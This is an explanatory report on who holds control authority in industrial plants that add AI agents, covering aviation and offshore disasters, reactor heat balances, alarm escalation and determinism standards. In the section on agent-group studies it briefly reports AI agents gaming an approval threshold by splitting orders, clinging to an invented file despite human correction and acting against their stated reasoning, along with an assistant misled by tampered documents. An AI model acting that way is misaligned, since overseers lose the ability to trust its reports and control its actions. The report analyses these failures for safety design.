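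In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it is too dangerous. According to MiGFlug, ICAO changed its rules to match in November 2003.

A clear rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew had begun to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to the Swiss investigators' conclusions, reposted by a forum user (Squawk7777, 2013). In a plant, a trip that closes a valve automatically doesn't give anyone this choice.

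Überlingen also shows that a lower-priority source of instructions needs to be notified when another source overrules it. The controller had no display of the TCAS advice, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report, partly because a third aircraft was calling on another frequency. He believed he had solved the problem and had turned to that aircraft.

Plant controllers have a milder version of this problem, called windup. If a selector overrides a controller, the error persists, so the controller keeps increasing its output. When it regains control of the valve, it overcorrects. Engineers prevent this by sending the controller the command that actually reached the valve. An AI agent that shares a process with other controllers needs the same information, or it will plan its next action as if the last one had taken effect.

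### Gaps and overlaps

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a general account of such cases in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats accidents as failures of control. Each controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of what state the process is in and how it will respond. An action that looks safe under the model can be dangerous if the model is wrong.

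When there are several controllers, each controller's model also has to cover what the others are doing. Drawing on the French psychologist Jacques Leplat, Leveson identifies two places where this tends to go wrong. The first is the boundary between neighbouring responsibilities, where each controller may leave a task to the other. Leplat's example was a steelworks where a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When the signal failed, nobody repaired it, because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to act. The second is an overlap, where two controllers influence the same thing and their actions can conflict or have side effects that neither expected.

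At Überlingen, authority overlapped, and the controller's mistaken picture of the traffic made this worse. He assumed that the Boeing was still at 36,000 feet, so sending the Tupolev down made sense to him. On Deepwater Horizon, the authority of the master and the installation manager overlapped, but there was also something closer to a gap in control. Several gas alarms reached the bridge, but nobody there shut down the engines, which could have ignited the gas. The U.S. Coast Guard investigators attributed this more to missing training and procedures than to divided command, but the effect on the rig's safety was much the same as if each person had expected another to act.

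The rule of one writer per output prevents two programs from sending conflicting commands to the cooling valve. But it can still leave a task unassigned, such as detecting that cooling water is running short across the site. Programs can also overlap further downstream, when each commands its own valve but both valves affect the same temperature. Leveson's hazard analysis method looks for unassigned tasks and both kinds of overlap, and AI agents seem most likely to create the downstream kind.

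### Two agents and one temperature

Suppose the owner of the example reactor installs two agents with direct control. The throughput agent is rewarded for production and may raise the feed rate by up to 10%. The energy agent is rewarded for saving energy and may cut the cooling by up to 10%. Each agent controls one valve, and nothing else writes to that valve, so each valve has one recognised source of commands. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

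The effects follow from a simple heat balance. The reactor runs at 150 °C and its cooling jacket at 70 °C, a difference of 80 °C. When the reactor's temperature is steady, the jacket removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it. The temperature difference is therefore proportional to the heat produced and inversely proportional to the strength of the cooling. Nearly all the feed reacts soon after it enters, so 10% more feed produces 10% more heat.

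| Action | Temperature difference | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent acts | 80 °C | 150 °C |
| Feed up 10% | 80 × 1.1 = 88 °C | 158 °C |
| Cooling down 10% | 80 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 89 °C | 159 °C |
| Both | 80 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 98 °C | 168 °C |

An engineer who checked each agent separately would find that neither can set off the alarm at 160 °C. If their increases of 8 °C and 9 °C simply added up, the two agents together would take the reactor to 167 °C. The balance gives slightly more, because the weaker cooling also has to remove the extra heat. Either way, the reactor passes its alarm and settles 2 or 3 °C below the trip, even though both agents stay within their limits and every valve, sensor and program is working.

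The agents can still conflict even if each can see the temperature. Suppose the energy agent cuts the cooling only if it predicts that the reactor will stay below 160 °C. At the heating rate assumed for the example, the reactor takes nearly three hours to complete about two thirds of any temperature change. Twenty minutes after the throughput agent raised the feed, the temperature would be up by only about 1 °C, to 151 °C. The energy agent would add the 9 °C rise expected from its own action, predict just under 160 °C, and cut the cooling. To avoid the conflict, it needs to know what the other agent has done as well as the current temperature.

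The slow response also hides the cause. If both agents acted at the same time, the alarm would sound about two and a half hours later, so an operator checking what had just changed would find nothing.

The agents' conflict doesn't burst the reactor. Without a further failure, the temperature levels off before reaching the trip, and the trip and relief valve are still in place. But the conflict leaves the operator very little time to deal with a new fault. If the cooling failed completely at 168 °C, the temperature would reach the trip in about 4 minutes, compared with 40 minutes from normal operation, although the alarm would have given the operator earlier warning.

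An engineer learns less from checking each agent separately as the number of agents grows. Ten agents require ten separate checks, but they form 45 pairs, and there are 1,023 possible combinations of one or more agents at their limits. A joint limit on the agents' total effect would resolve this particular conflict. An ordinary temperature loop between the agents and the cooling valve might also resolve it, if the valve could open further. Either remedy requires someone to have noticed that the two agents affect the same temperature.

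### What studies of agent groups have found

Most published evidence about how groups of agents fail comes from language models doing office work or writing software. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, consider agents that all belong to one organisation, as a plant's agents might. They argue that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own, and describe six ways such a group can fail.

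Two of the six concern information. An agent may accept another's mistake and build on it, or agents may misunderstand each other's messages. Another two, shared blind spots and a tendency to agree, mainly affect whether one agent can reliably check another. The last two resemble the reactor's problem. Agents may fail to account for what others know or are about to do, and agents with separate objectives may work against each other.

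One of their invented examples has almost the same structure as the reactor conflict. A forecasting agent tells two others that demand for retro games consoles will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders a huge stock, assuming that prices will stay the same. The pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Either response might be reasonable alone, but together they leave the company with warehouses full of consoles that nobody will buy.

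In another example, one agent is rewarded for keeping products in stock and another for tying up as little cash as possible. The cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. The reactor's owner faces the same risk. A 10% limit on each change in feed gives little protection if an agent can make the change three times, so the limit has to apply to the total departure from normal.

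These examples explain what could go wrong, but they aren't evidence that it does. The same institute's later report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which attributed roughly one in three failures of such systems to poor coordination between agents. Some agents withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. Others drifted from the task or acted in ways that did not match their stated reasoning.

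This is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often groups of agents fail or whether a single agent would have done better at the same tasks.

Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak (2025) of three language models working in sequence, where the first planned, the second carried out the plan and the third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Adding a critic therefore seems a weak substitute for a reliable planner, at least in this arrangement.

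The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned that work, and its web summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), describes a more vivid case from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted. They all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list.

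None of this work involved controlling a plant, and there are good reasons not to apply its numbers to one. Agents that work with text can keep repeating a false belief as long as nothing contradicts it, whereas a thermometer reading will eventually contradict a false belief about a reactor's temperature. Reinforcement-learning agents like those at the Fadhili gas plant may not send one another messages, so they may have none to misunderstand. Reid and colleagues say only that their framework might extend to such agents. They also found from talking to industry that in mid-2026 organisations were rarely building systems of connected agents on purpose, so even office work offers limited operating experience.

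In *SoK* (2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, review how AI affects power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Their paper comes closer to the setting here, though its subject is security. It lists loss of control authority as one of five kinds of risk, and names unsafe handovers, badly specified objectives and decisions at machine speed as causes.

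Their main illustration is an imagined incident at an electricity grid. An attacker has tampered with the documents that an AI assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time accepts it. The formal rule of one decision-maker holds because only the operator issues commands, but in practice the assistant has made the decision. A company can't assume that keeping its AI at the advisory grade settles who is in charge, particularly if its operators accept nearly everything the AI proposes.

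The reactor conflict follows from a heat balance and two separately set limits, so it does not depend on any of these studies. It would arise just as easily between two simple programs that contain no AI.

### The objection from existing plants

That last point suggests the objection that ordinary plants could not run if several automatic decision-makers were dangerous in themselves. A large plant already has hundreds of control loops, often spread over many separate controllers, and they disturb one another all the time. Raising the feed to the example reactor disturbs the temperature loop, which opens the cooling valve and may lower the water pressure for the reactor next door. Engineers have handled this for decades by matching each valve to the measurement it affects most, tuning some loops to respond much more slowly than others, and putting closely linked valves under one advanced controller.

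Überlingen partly supports the objection. The TCAS units on the two aircraft belonged to different operators and coordinated correctly, with one advising a climb and the other a descent. The BFU investigators found no evidence that either had malfunctioned. The conflict came from a third decision-maker outside that arrangement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also acknowledges that none of the failures in its report is entirely new, but says that agents make them faster and larger, with fewer chances for people to step in.

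The usual reply is that conventional controllers interact in fixed ways that engineers can analyse. To see why this matters, suppose the throughput agent raises the feed by 0.5% whenever the cooling increases by 1%, because the extra cooling leaves room for more production. The energy agent raises the cooling by 0.6% whenever the feed increases by 1%. An initial 1% rise in feed then leads to a further rise of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3%, then 0.09%, and so on. The total rise in feed settles at 1% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4%.

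Now suppose the two responses are 1.2 and 0.9. Their product is 1.08, so each round of changes is 8% larger than the one before until the agents reach their limits. In this simplified picture, the changes shrink when the product is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Neither agent's response is dangerous by itself, and an engineer has to know both to tell which case applies.

The responses of two conventional controllers depend largely on tuning settings, which an engineer can look up, and on a model of the process. A learned agent has no such settings, so if it responded by 0.5 at 150 °C and by 1.2 at 157 °C, an engineer would discover this only by testing it at both temperatures. Retraining can also change the response. Reid and colleagues note that a new version of one model can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves, and that any agent needs testing again after an update.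 On the reactor, retraining the energy agent could make the pair unstable even if the throughput agent had not changed, so the tests would have to cover both agents together.

Still, the reply is usually overstated. Once its training stops, an agent can be as fixed as any other controller, and engineers can run two such agents together on a simulator thousands of times. Conventional plants are also harder to analyse than the reply implies, because valves stick, operators leave loops in manual, and tuning that suited last year's process may not suit this year's. The difference is largest for agents that keep learning during operation and for language models that can answer the same question in different ways.

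How closely the agents' valves are linked also matters. If two agents run units that barely affect each other, ordinary loop design methods should be adequate, with some extra testing. Feed and cooling on one reactor are closely linked, and the better precedent for them is the single model at Yokkaichi, which can account for each valve's effect when it moves the other. However, an error in a single model can affect both valves at once.

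## Escalation from alarm to operator to shutdown

A plant's control system will sometimes fail, even when it is clear who commands each valve, and whether the system consists of one model, two agents or ordinary loops. The problem then has to pass to an operator, and after that to an automatic shutdown, while there is still time to act. On the example reactor, a loss of cooling would go through these steps.

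| Step | Time since cooling failed | Temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0 to 20 minutes | 150 to 160 °C | The control system tries to correct the rise |
| Alarm | 20 minutes | 160 °C | A horn sounds and a message appears |
| Diagnosis and action | 20 to 40 minutes | 160 to 170 °C | The operator finds the cause, then starts a standby pump or shuts the feed |
| Trip | 40 minutes | 170 °C | The safety system closes the feed valve |
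| Relief | 80 minutes | 190 °C | The relief valve vents the vessel |
| Site emergency | From 80 minutes, or at any leak | Any | Staff clear the area, call the emergency services and warn neighbouring plants |

The later steps cost more because a trip stops production and the relief valve releases some of the vessel's contents, so companies want the operator to solve the problem first. Bridges (2017) argues in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* that a person can also recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. The reactor's trip would close the feed valve at a reading of 170 °C even if the reading were false.

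### When an operator counts as a protection layer

Having an alarm and an operator is not enough to claim credit for a protection layer. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats them as one function made up of a sensor, the horn or message, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to act. If the operator presses the right button and the standby pump doesn't start, the layer has failed. HSE expects more documentation, training, maintenance and testing for an alarm in such a function than for one that protects product quality.

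The alarm must also require a response from the operator. The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes the main American standard on alarms, and ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats the standard's definition of an alarm as a signal of a condition "requiring a timely response". A message that the reactor has reached 155 °C isn't an alarm in this sense if the operator doesn't need to do anything about it. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time for it.

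Bridges recommends a written troubleshooting guide for each credited alarm. It covers the immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to work around it. Operators will often have no time to read the guide during a real event, so they need to practise, perhaps with one drill per operator per alarm each year. Bridges also asks whether the operator is strong enough to close a valve by hand and will be safe afterwards. An operator whose own mistake caused the problem gets no credit for correcting it, because the tiredness or confusion that led to the mistake may still be present.

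In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016) says companies tend to claim credit for protection layers too easily. He says a complete layer has to "detect, think and do", but claims often cover only the detecting. He also says HSE would refuse credit if the operator has other demands on their time. Taken literally, that would rule out most operators, since few have only one alarm to respond to, but it is a fair warning for a plant that plans to have one person supervise several AI agents.

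These conditions leave authority mostly implicit. An operator who must phone a manager before shutting the feed has less time than the calculation assumes, and none if the manager doesn't answer. At T2 Laboratories, the reactor burst ten minutes after the phone call to the owners. The written response therefore needs to state that the operator may stop production without asking anyone.

### How much time is enough

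*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) calculates the time available by dividing the gap between the alarm value and the hazardous value by the rate of change. If the operator of the example reactor has to act before the trip, the time available is (170 − 160) ÷ 0.5 = 20 minutes.

They take their minimum from EEMUA 191, a widely used alarm guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body. They report that the 2007 edition recommended at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a protection layer. EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth edition, so the figure may have changed. Bridges accepts much less. He wants more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. But he says the response should usually take no more than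 half the time available, which presumably leaves the rest for the process to recover.

The reactor only just passes, since its 20 minutes are at the bottom of EEMUA's range. Under Bridges's rule, the operator has to finish within half that time, and 10 minutes is enough to respond from the control room but not if the response involves walking to a valve. If the reaction rate doubled with every 10 °C, the operator would have about 7 minutes between alarm and trip. Half of that is about 3.5 minutes, which is below even Bridges's lower limit.

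Real alarms fail this test too. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults on a distillation column in a para-xylene plant. In one, a valve closed and cut off the refrigerant to a condenser, so the gas reaching a compressor grew hotter. The alarm was set at 80 °C and the compressor's limit was 120 °C. In all three cases, the time between the alarm and the limit was well below 20 minutes. They concluded that none of the alarms could serve as a protection layer; when a process moves that fast, the protection has to be automatic.

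### Alarm floods

An operator who has time to respond to one alarm may not have time for fifty. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, collects limits from the ISA standard, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
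| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

The average comes from an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process start to recover. A flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Even the target of 1% of the time in flood allows nearly 88 hours a year, and the operator is likely to be needed most during those hours.

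Many plants far exceed these figures. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, but the trade magazine Chemical Engineering describes rates of more than a thousand a day as common in the industry.

The standard example is the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, which exploded on 24 July 1994. A lightning strike had upset the process, and for several hours operators received an alarm every two or three seconds, according to *Alarm management*, a page on Human Factors 101, a website about human error in industry. They didn't notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with. If split evenly, that would be about 125 per operator in ten minutes, more than twelve times the limit in the table.

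The operators at Milford Haven had a clear chain of escalation on paper. The alarms reached the right people, but the alarms themselves kept them from seeing the critical problem.

### Piper Alpha

Escalation may also have to reach beyond the plant where the trouble starts. Closing the example reactor's feed valve protects the reactor, but if the plant next door supplies the feed, someone there has to know to stop sending it.

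On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 men (Hansard, 1990). The platform gathered gas from two others, Tartan and Claymore, and sent it to shore with its own (Human Factors 101, *Piper Alpha*). The oil and gas lines connected to Piper ruptured one by one. The Loss Prevention Bulletin puts the flames at about 200 metres high and the peak release of energy at about 100 gigawatts, three times the UK's total rate of energy use.

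Communication had broken down before the leak. Maintenance staff routinely signed off permits and left them in the control room or the safety office, and the lead operators didn't review suspended permits at shift changes. The gas probably escaped where a relief valve was missing. Someone had written down that the equipment was unfit to run, but no one was responsible for making sure the next shift knew.

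The first explosions cut Piper Alpha's communications with the other platforms, which delayed their shutdown because the managers on Tartan and Claymore had to decide about a platform they couldn't reach. Popular accounts often blame those managers for continuing production because they lacked permission to stop, but the loss of communications is a simpler explanation for at least part of the delay. Under either explanation, the weakness was that shutdown depended on someone being told to stop or feeling sure enough to stop without being told.

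A faster shutdown almost certainly wouldn't have prevented the Piper Alpha disaster. Stopping production would have left gas in the pipelines that could still feed the fire, and nobody could have released it quickly. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management*, records that operators had packed the Claymore line with gas to about 1,000 pounds per square inch, roughly 70 times atmospheric pressure, a few days before the accident and had kept it topped up from Tartan.

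The case is still a warning for linked plants, with or without AI. If an agent runs the unit that supplies the reactor's feed, its designers must decide what it should do when messages from the reactor stop. An agent that assumes the reactor is running normally unless told otherwise will keep sending feed. A safer rule is for the supplying unit to stop, or reduce its flow, unless it keeps receiving confirmation that the reactor is running normally.

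### Agents in the time budget

Suppose the reactor's owner sends the 160 °C alarm to three agents first, to spare the operator false alarms. One checks the thermometer, one looks for the cause, and one tries a remedy. Each spends 4 minutes diagnosing and retrying before passing the problem on.

The agents use 12 of the 20 minutes, so the operator hears about the problem at 166 °C with 8 minutes left. That is well below EEMUA's minimum and less than Bridges's figure for work out in the plant. Bridges's rule is that the response should take no more than half the time available, which is 10 minutes here, and the agents alone have exceeded that. If the reaction sped up as it heated, the trip would act while the second agent was still working. In any of these cases, it would be hard to justify crediting the operator with a tenfold reduction in risk.

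The owner could set the alarm to sound earlier. To give the agents 12 minutes and still leave the operator 20, the owner would have to lower the alarm setpoint by 6 °C (12 minutes × 0.5 °C per minute), to 154 °C. But in the earlier example, the throughput agent could take the reactor to 158 °C while staying within its own limit, so a 154 °C alarm would sound during ordinary operation and operators would learn to ignore it.

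Running the three agents at the same time would cut their share to 4 minutes, provided none needs another's output. It is better to send the alarm to the operator and the agents together, so that the operator's 20 minutes start at once and any diagnosis from the agents is extra help. The operator loses the benefit of filtering only for the few alarms that the safety calculation relies on.

### Trouble that never reaches the operator

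The time budget assumes that the alarm sounds. Agents can also prevent that, simply by doing their job well.

Suppose deposits build up in the reactor's cooling jacket over several months and weaken the cooling by 20%. If nothing else changed, the temperature difference between reactor and jacket would rise from 80 °C to 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 °C, and the reactor would reach its trip temperature of 170 °C. A controller that increases the cooling to compensate keeps the reactor at 150 °C, which hides the deposits. The operator sees a normal temperature even though the reactor has used up much of its spare cooling.

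Ordinary control loops can also hide a loss of cooling by compensating for it, and engineers catch this with an alarm on the cooling valve, which has to open further than usual. The loss is harder to catch when an agent controls both feed and cooling. If the reactor lost a fifth of its cooling, the agent could hold it at 150 °C by raising the cooling effort by about 12% and cutting the feed by about 11%. An alarm set to go off when either one changed by 15% would stay silent. The remedy is to monitor the two together, for example as cooling effort per tonne of feed, and to have someone decide in advance what value should bring in the operator.

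An agent that filters alarms can hide a real problem from operators. Operators already "shelve" nuisance alarms, silencing them for a limited time, and they know which ones they have shelved. A learned filter may suppress different alarms from one day to the next. If it has learned that a particular alarm nearly always clears by itself, it may also suppress that alarm on the rare occasion when it doesn't clear.

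Several agents can also pass a problem among themselves without solving it. For example, the cooling agent reports low water pressure to the utilities agent, which finds its pumps running normally and refers the matter to the maintenance agent, which schedules an inspection for Thursday. Each handover looks reasonable in the log. This resembles the steelworks signal in the previous section, except that the two departments there merely waited, while the agents keep acting. A fixed deadline solves most of this. If the pressure hasn't recovered within, say, five minutes of the first report, the problem goes to a named person, even if the agents are still working on it.

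### Too many requests, or none

CISA and its partners recommend keeping a person in the loop when AI actively controls equipment, but approving requests also takes the operator's time. If three agents each ask for approval once every ten minutes, the operator gets three requests in that time, on top of any alarms. Three alarms in ten minutes would put the console in the "poor" category of the IChemE Safety Centre's table. A request may take less effort than an alarm, but only if the operator approves it without much thought, which makes the approval a weak safeguard.

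An agent that adjusts the reactor every 10 seconds without asking the operator will have adjusted it 72 times after 12 minutes. An operator who takes over at that point needs to know the valve positions, what the agent was trying to do and which of its adjustments have not yet taken full effect.

Part of this depends on display design. A screen that shows "cooling weakened by 20%; feed reduced to compensate" is more useful to an operator than 72 lines of valve commands. Someone still has to check that the summary is correct, especially if a language model writes it.

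### The case for AI triage

Alarm floods are the best argument for adding agents to the escalation chain. Nobody can read 25 alarms a minute, so the operators at Milford Haven were already filtering them without a plan. Software that grouped the alarms by cause and put the vessel that was filling at the top of the screen might have helped them respond in time.

To cut 275 alarms in 11 minutes to the limit of 10 in 10 minutes for a single console, an AI filter would have to hide about 96% of them and still show the one about the vessel. It would have to do this during an upset unlike most of its training data. CISA and its partners warn that AI may also generate false alarms of its own, which would distract operators and add to their load.

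Companies also have simpler ways to reduce alarm floods. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, because fixing them brings a large improvement for little work. If that isn't enough, a team reviews the whole list and removes alarms that need no response. These methods are slow, but the resulting alarm system behaves the same way in every upset. AI triage makes most sense for what remains after that work. A plant that uses AI triage instead will depend on it every day and face the original flood whenever it fails.

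### Automation bias and taking over

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them enough. Thapa and colleagues list it among the ways people lose control of AI in critical infrastructure. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on an AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it, and suggest training them to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. Both warnings are based on reasoning, and neither source measures how often plant operators accept bad advice or how quickly they can take over.

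Some general research on automation is encouraging. Experiments have found that people working with reliable automation perform better as it takes on more of the task, and that a person who intervenes can make the result worse. At Yokkaichi, the operators' phone calls during the first long run suggest that they were at first inclined to distrust the system.

Whether an AI adviser helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the reactor's operator fails to deal with 1 alarm in 10 when working alone, 1 in 20 when given correct advice, and 1 in 2 when given wrong advice.

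| How often the advice is wrong | Chance that the operator fails |
|---|---|
| Never | 5% |
| 1 time in 20 | About 7% |
| 1 time in 9 | 10%, the same as without AI |
| 1 time in 5 | 14% |

Even an operator who accepts half of all bad advice is better off with the AI if it is wrong in fewer than 1 in 9 upsets serious enough to set off the alarm. However, an adviser that is right 99% of the time in normal operation could still be wrong in 1 upset out of 5, because upsets are rare and differ from one another.

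A useful trial would put trained operators in a simulator, give them AI advice that is wrong in a known share of upsets, and compare them with operators who have no AI. It would record how often they caught the errors and how long they took to regain control. That time matters as much as the error rate because it uses up part of the operator's 20 minutes.

### NuHF-Claw

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of AI agents meant to monitor the operator as well as the plant in nuclear control rooms. Operators in these rooms now work through layers of computer screens instead of walls of switches. According to the paper, this change has reduced the share of incidents due to human error from 49% to 41%, but has also created new mistakes, such as getting lost between screens.

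NuHF-Claw starts with a neural network that reads 33 plant measurements and identifies what has gone wrong. One agent then finds the relevant emergency procedure and works out which buttons and screens each step requires. A second simulates the operator's attention and memory to predict how long the steps will take and where confusion is likely. A third uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator navigate between screens, but if it is high, the system can only suggest actions, which the operator has to approve.

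Xiao and colleagues tested it on a full-scale simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, using shutdown procedures. The participants were graduate students in nuclear science, not licensed operators, and they had an incentive to work quickly. Xiao and colleagues first give the number of participants as three and later as six. Each participant spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task, and the data total about three hours, which fits six people better than three.

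The researchers measured how people moved through the screens, how long they took and, using a questionnaire, how hard the work felt. They report that the predicted times and workloads closely matched these measurements. The plant was simulated, and the risk of human error was calculated rather than based on a count of mistakes. They didn't compare people working with NuHF-Claw and without it, so the study can't show that the system prevents errors. The clearest improvement they describe came from a paper card on which participants circled each action before taking it and crossed it off afterwards. They credit the card with eliminating skipped steps.

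The safety gate requires approval when it classifies the operator as overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when an approval is least reliable. This preserves the operator's formal authority but gives an overloaded person another decision to make. The language model's risk estimate can also take up to 150 seconds, or 2.5 of the 20 minutes on the example reactor, and the operator's condition may have changed by the time it arrives. If the operator really is overloaded, taking a decision away would be safer, for example by letting the trip act or handing the loop to a simpler controller.

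## What determinism means and which parts of it AI systems lose

The trip should act if neither the control system nor the operator corrects a problem in time, and the reactor's calculation is based on the trip being deterministic. "Deterministic" covers four properties. A safety controller has all four, but an AI system may have only some of them.

Repeatability means the same input gives the same output. Bounded response time means the output always arrives within a known time. Analysability means an engineer can work out what the system will do from a specification, without trying it. Constancy means the system will behave next year as it does today.

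### How a safety controller gets all four

The reactor's trip runs on a small industrial computer whose program amounts to one rule: if the temperature is 170 °C or more, close the feed valve. The computer repeats a scan cycle in which it reads the thermometer, runs the program from first line to last and then sets the output to the valve. Suppose each cycle takes 100 milliseconds.

The fixed order makes the trip repeatable, because nothing that happens halfway through a cycle can change the result. The yearly test depends on this repeatability. A single test reveals a stuck valve, because the trip fails every test until someone repairs it. But a trip that ignored 1 high reading in 10 at random would pass a single test nine times out of ten, and the plant would go on trusting it.

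The scan cycle also limits the response time. If the temperature passes 170 °C just after the computer has read the thermometer, the computer detects this at the next reading and responds by the end of that cycle, within 200 milliseconds. The reactor warms by less than 0.002 °C in that time, and the valve takes far longer to close. A watchdog, a separate timer that the program has to restart in every cycle, enforces the limit. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and cuts power to the output, and a spring closes the feed valve. The catalogue of techniques in IEC 61508 (British edition, BSI 2000) has a heading for "temporal and logical program sequence monitoring", which means checking that a program's steps run on time and in the right order.

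Engineers write safety programs in a restricted language so that the programs can be analysed, often as diagrams of simple logic blocks. This language leaves out features that make behaviour hard to predict, such as loops that might never end. The trip makes only one comparison, so tests at 169 °C and 171 °C check nearly all of its logic.

Engineers keep the program constant by locking it once it has passed its checks. A key switch or password prevents casual changes, and the controller can regularly compute a checksum, a number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program.

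IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software, lists most of these measures in its tables of techniques. An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) goes through the tables and considers which techniques suit AI. The document is an unchanged copy of an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, so it offers guidance rather than requirements.

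On this assessment, guaranteeing a maximum cycle time and fixing in advance how much memory a program can use both work for AI as they do for other software. A restricted programming language suits the general-purpose code that runs a model but is very difficult to apply to the model itself. For example, the code that multiplies a neural network's numbers could meet the standard, but the numbers themselves, which determine the network's behaviour, could not. The one technique the annex rejects outright for AI is designing software to keep little or no record of earlier inputs.

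### What IEC 61508-3 recommends on AI

IEC 61508-3 also mentions AI by name. The 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices.

The post treats this as guidance on AI in general, but the row's title in the Bureau of Indian Standards annex, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", suggests that it covers only the use of AI to correct faults in a safety system. Using a neural network to estimate the temperature for a trip is a different application. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, and Analog Devices quotes a passage from another part of the standard that is favourable to using AI to support "supervisory actions". The row is therefore weak evidence for or against most of the systems that plants might install.

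The standards bodies are reviewing the row, and the next edition should deal with AI more directly. A project record for IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, shows that the new software part reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026.

A draft of the new edition on the website of BSI, the British standards body, refers to technology classes like those in the technical report. Engineers can develop and check class I AI, such as a simple formula whose values they can inspect, with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods are known. The draft applies to class I, and to class II in combination with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The companion isn't finished either. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains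 examples, and the comment period for a committee draft of it closed in April 2026.

### Three kinds of AI compared with the trip

AI systems differ a great deal in which properties they keep. In this table, a hosted model is one that runs on a supplier's servers.

| System | Repeatable | Bounded response time | Analysable | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
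| Frozen neural network | Yes, on the same hardware and software | Yes | Only in part | Yes |
| Controller that keeps learning | Only until its next update | Usually | Only in part | No |
| Hosted language model | Not by default | No | No | Only if the supplier keeps the version fixed |

Suppose a frozen network, one whose training has ended, estimates the reactor's temperature from 20 other readings, using two layers of 64 units. Each estimate takes 20 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 5,440 multiplications, whatever the readings are. Even a processor that does only a million multiplications a second would finish in about 5 milliseconds, well within the scan cycle.

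No part of the network corresponds to a rule such as "if cooling has failed, the estimate must not be too low". Training data take the place of a specification, as the Bureau of Indian Standards explains, so engineers can't trace the network's behaviour back to a requirement. They also can't add one safeguard without affecting the others. Adding more examples of cooling failure to the training data, for instance, might change how the network responds to a blocked feed line.

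Exhaustive testing can't fill the gap. Even with just 10 values for each of the 20 readings, there are 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3 million years to test at a million a second.

Repeatability is also of limited use here, because a plant hardly ever produces the same 20 readings twice. An engineer wants to know whether a system that was right at 169.8 °C will also be right at 170.1 °C. The engineer can see this at a glance from the trip's rule, but may not be able to tell with a complex network. A very small change in the network's inputs, even ordinary sensor noise, can sometimes change its output considerably, so a deterministic model can still seem to behave at random.

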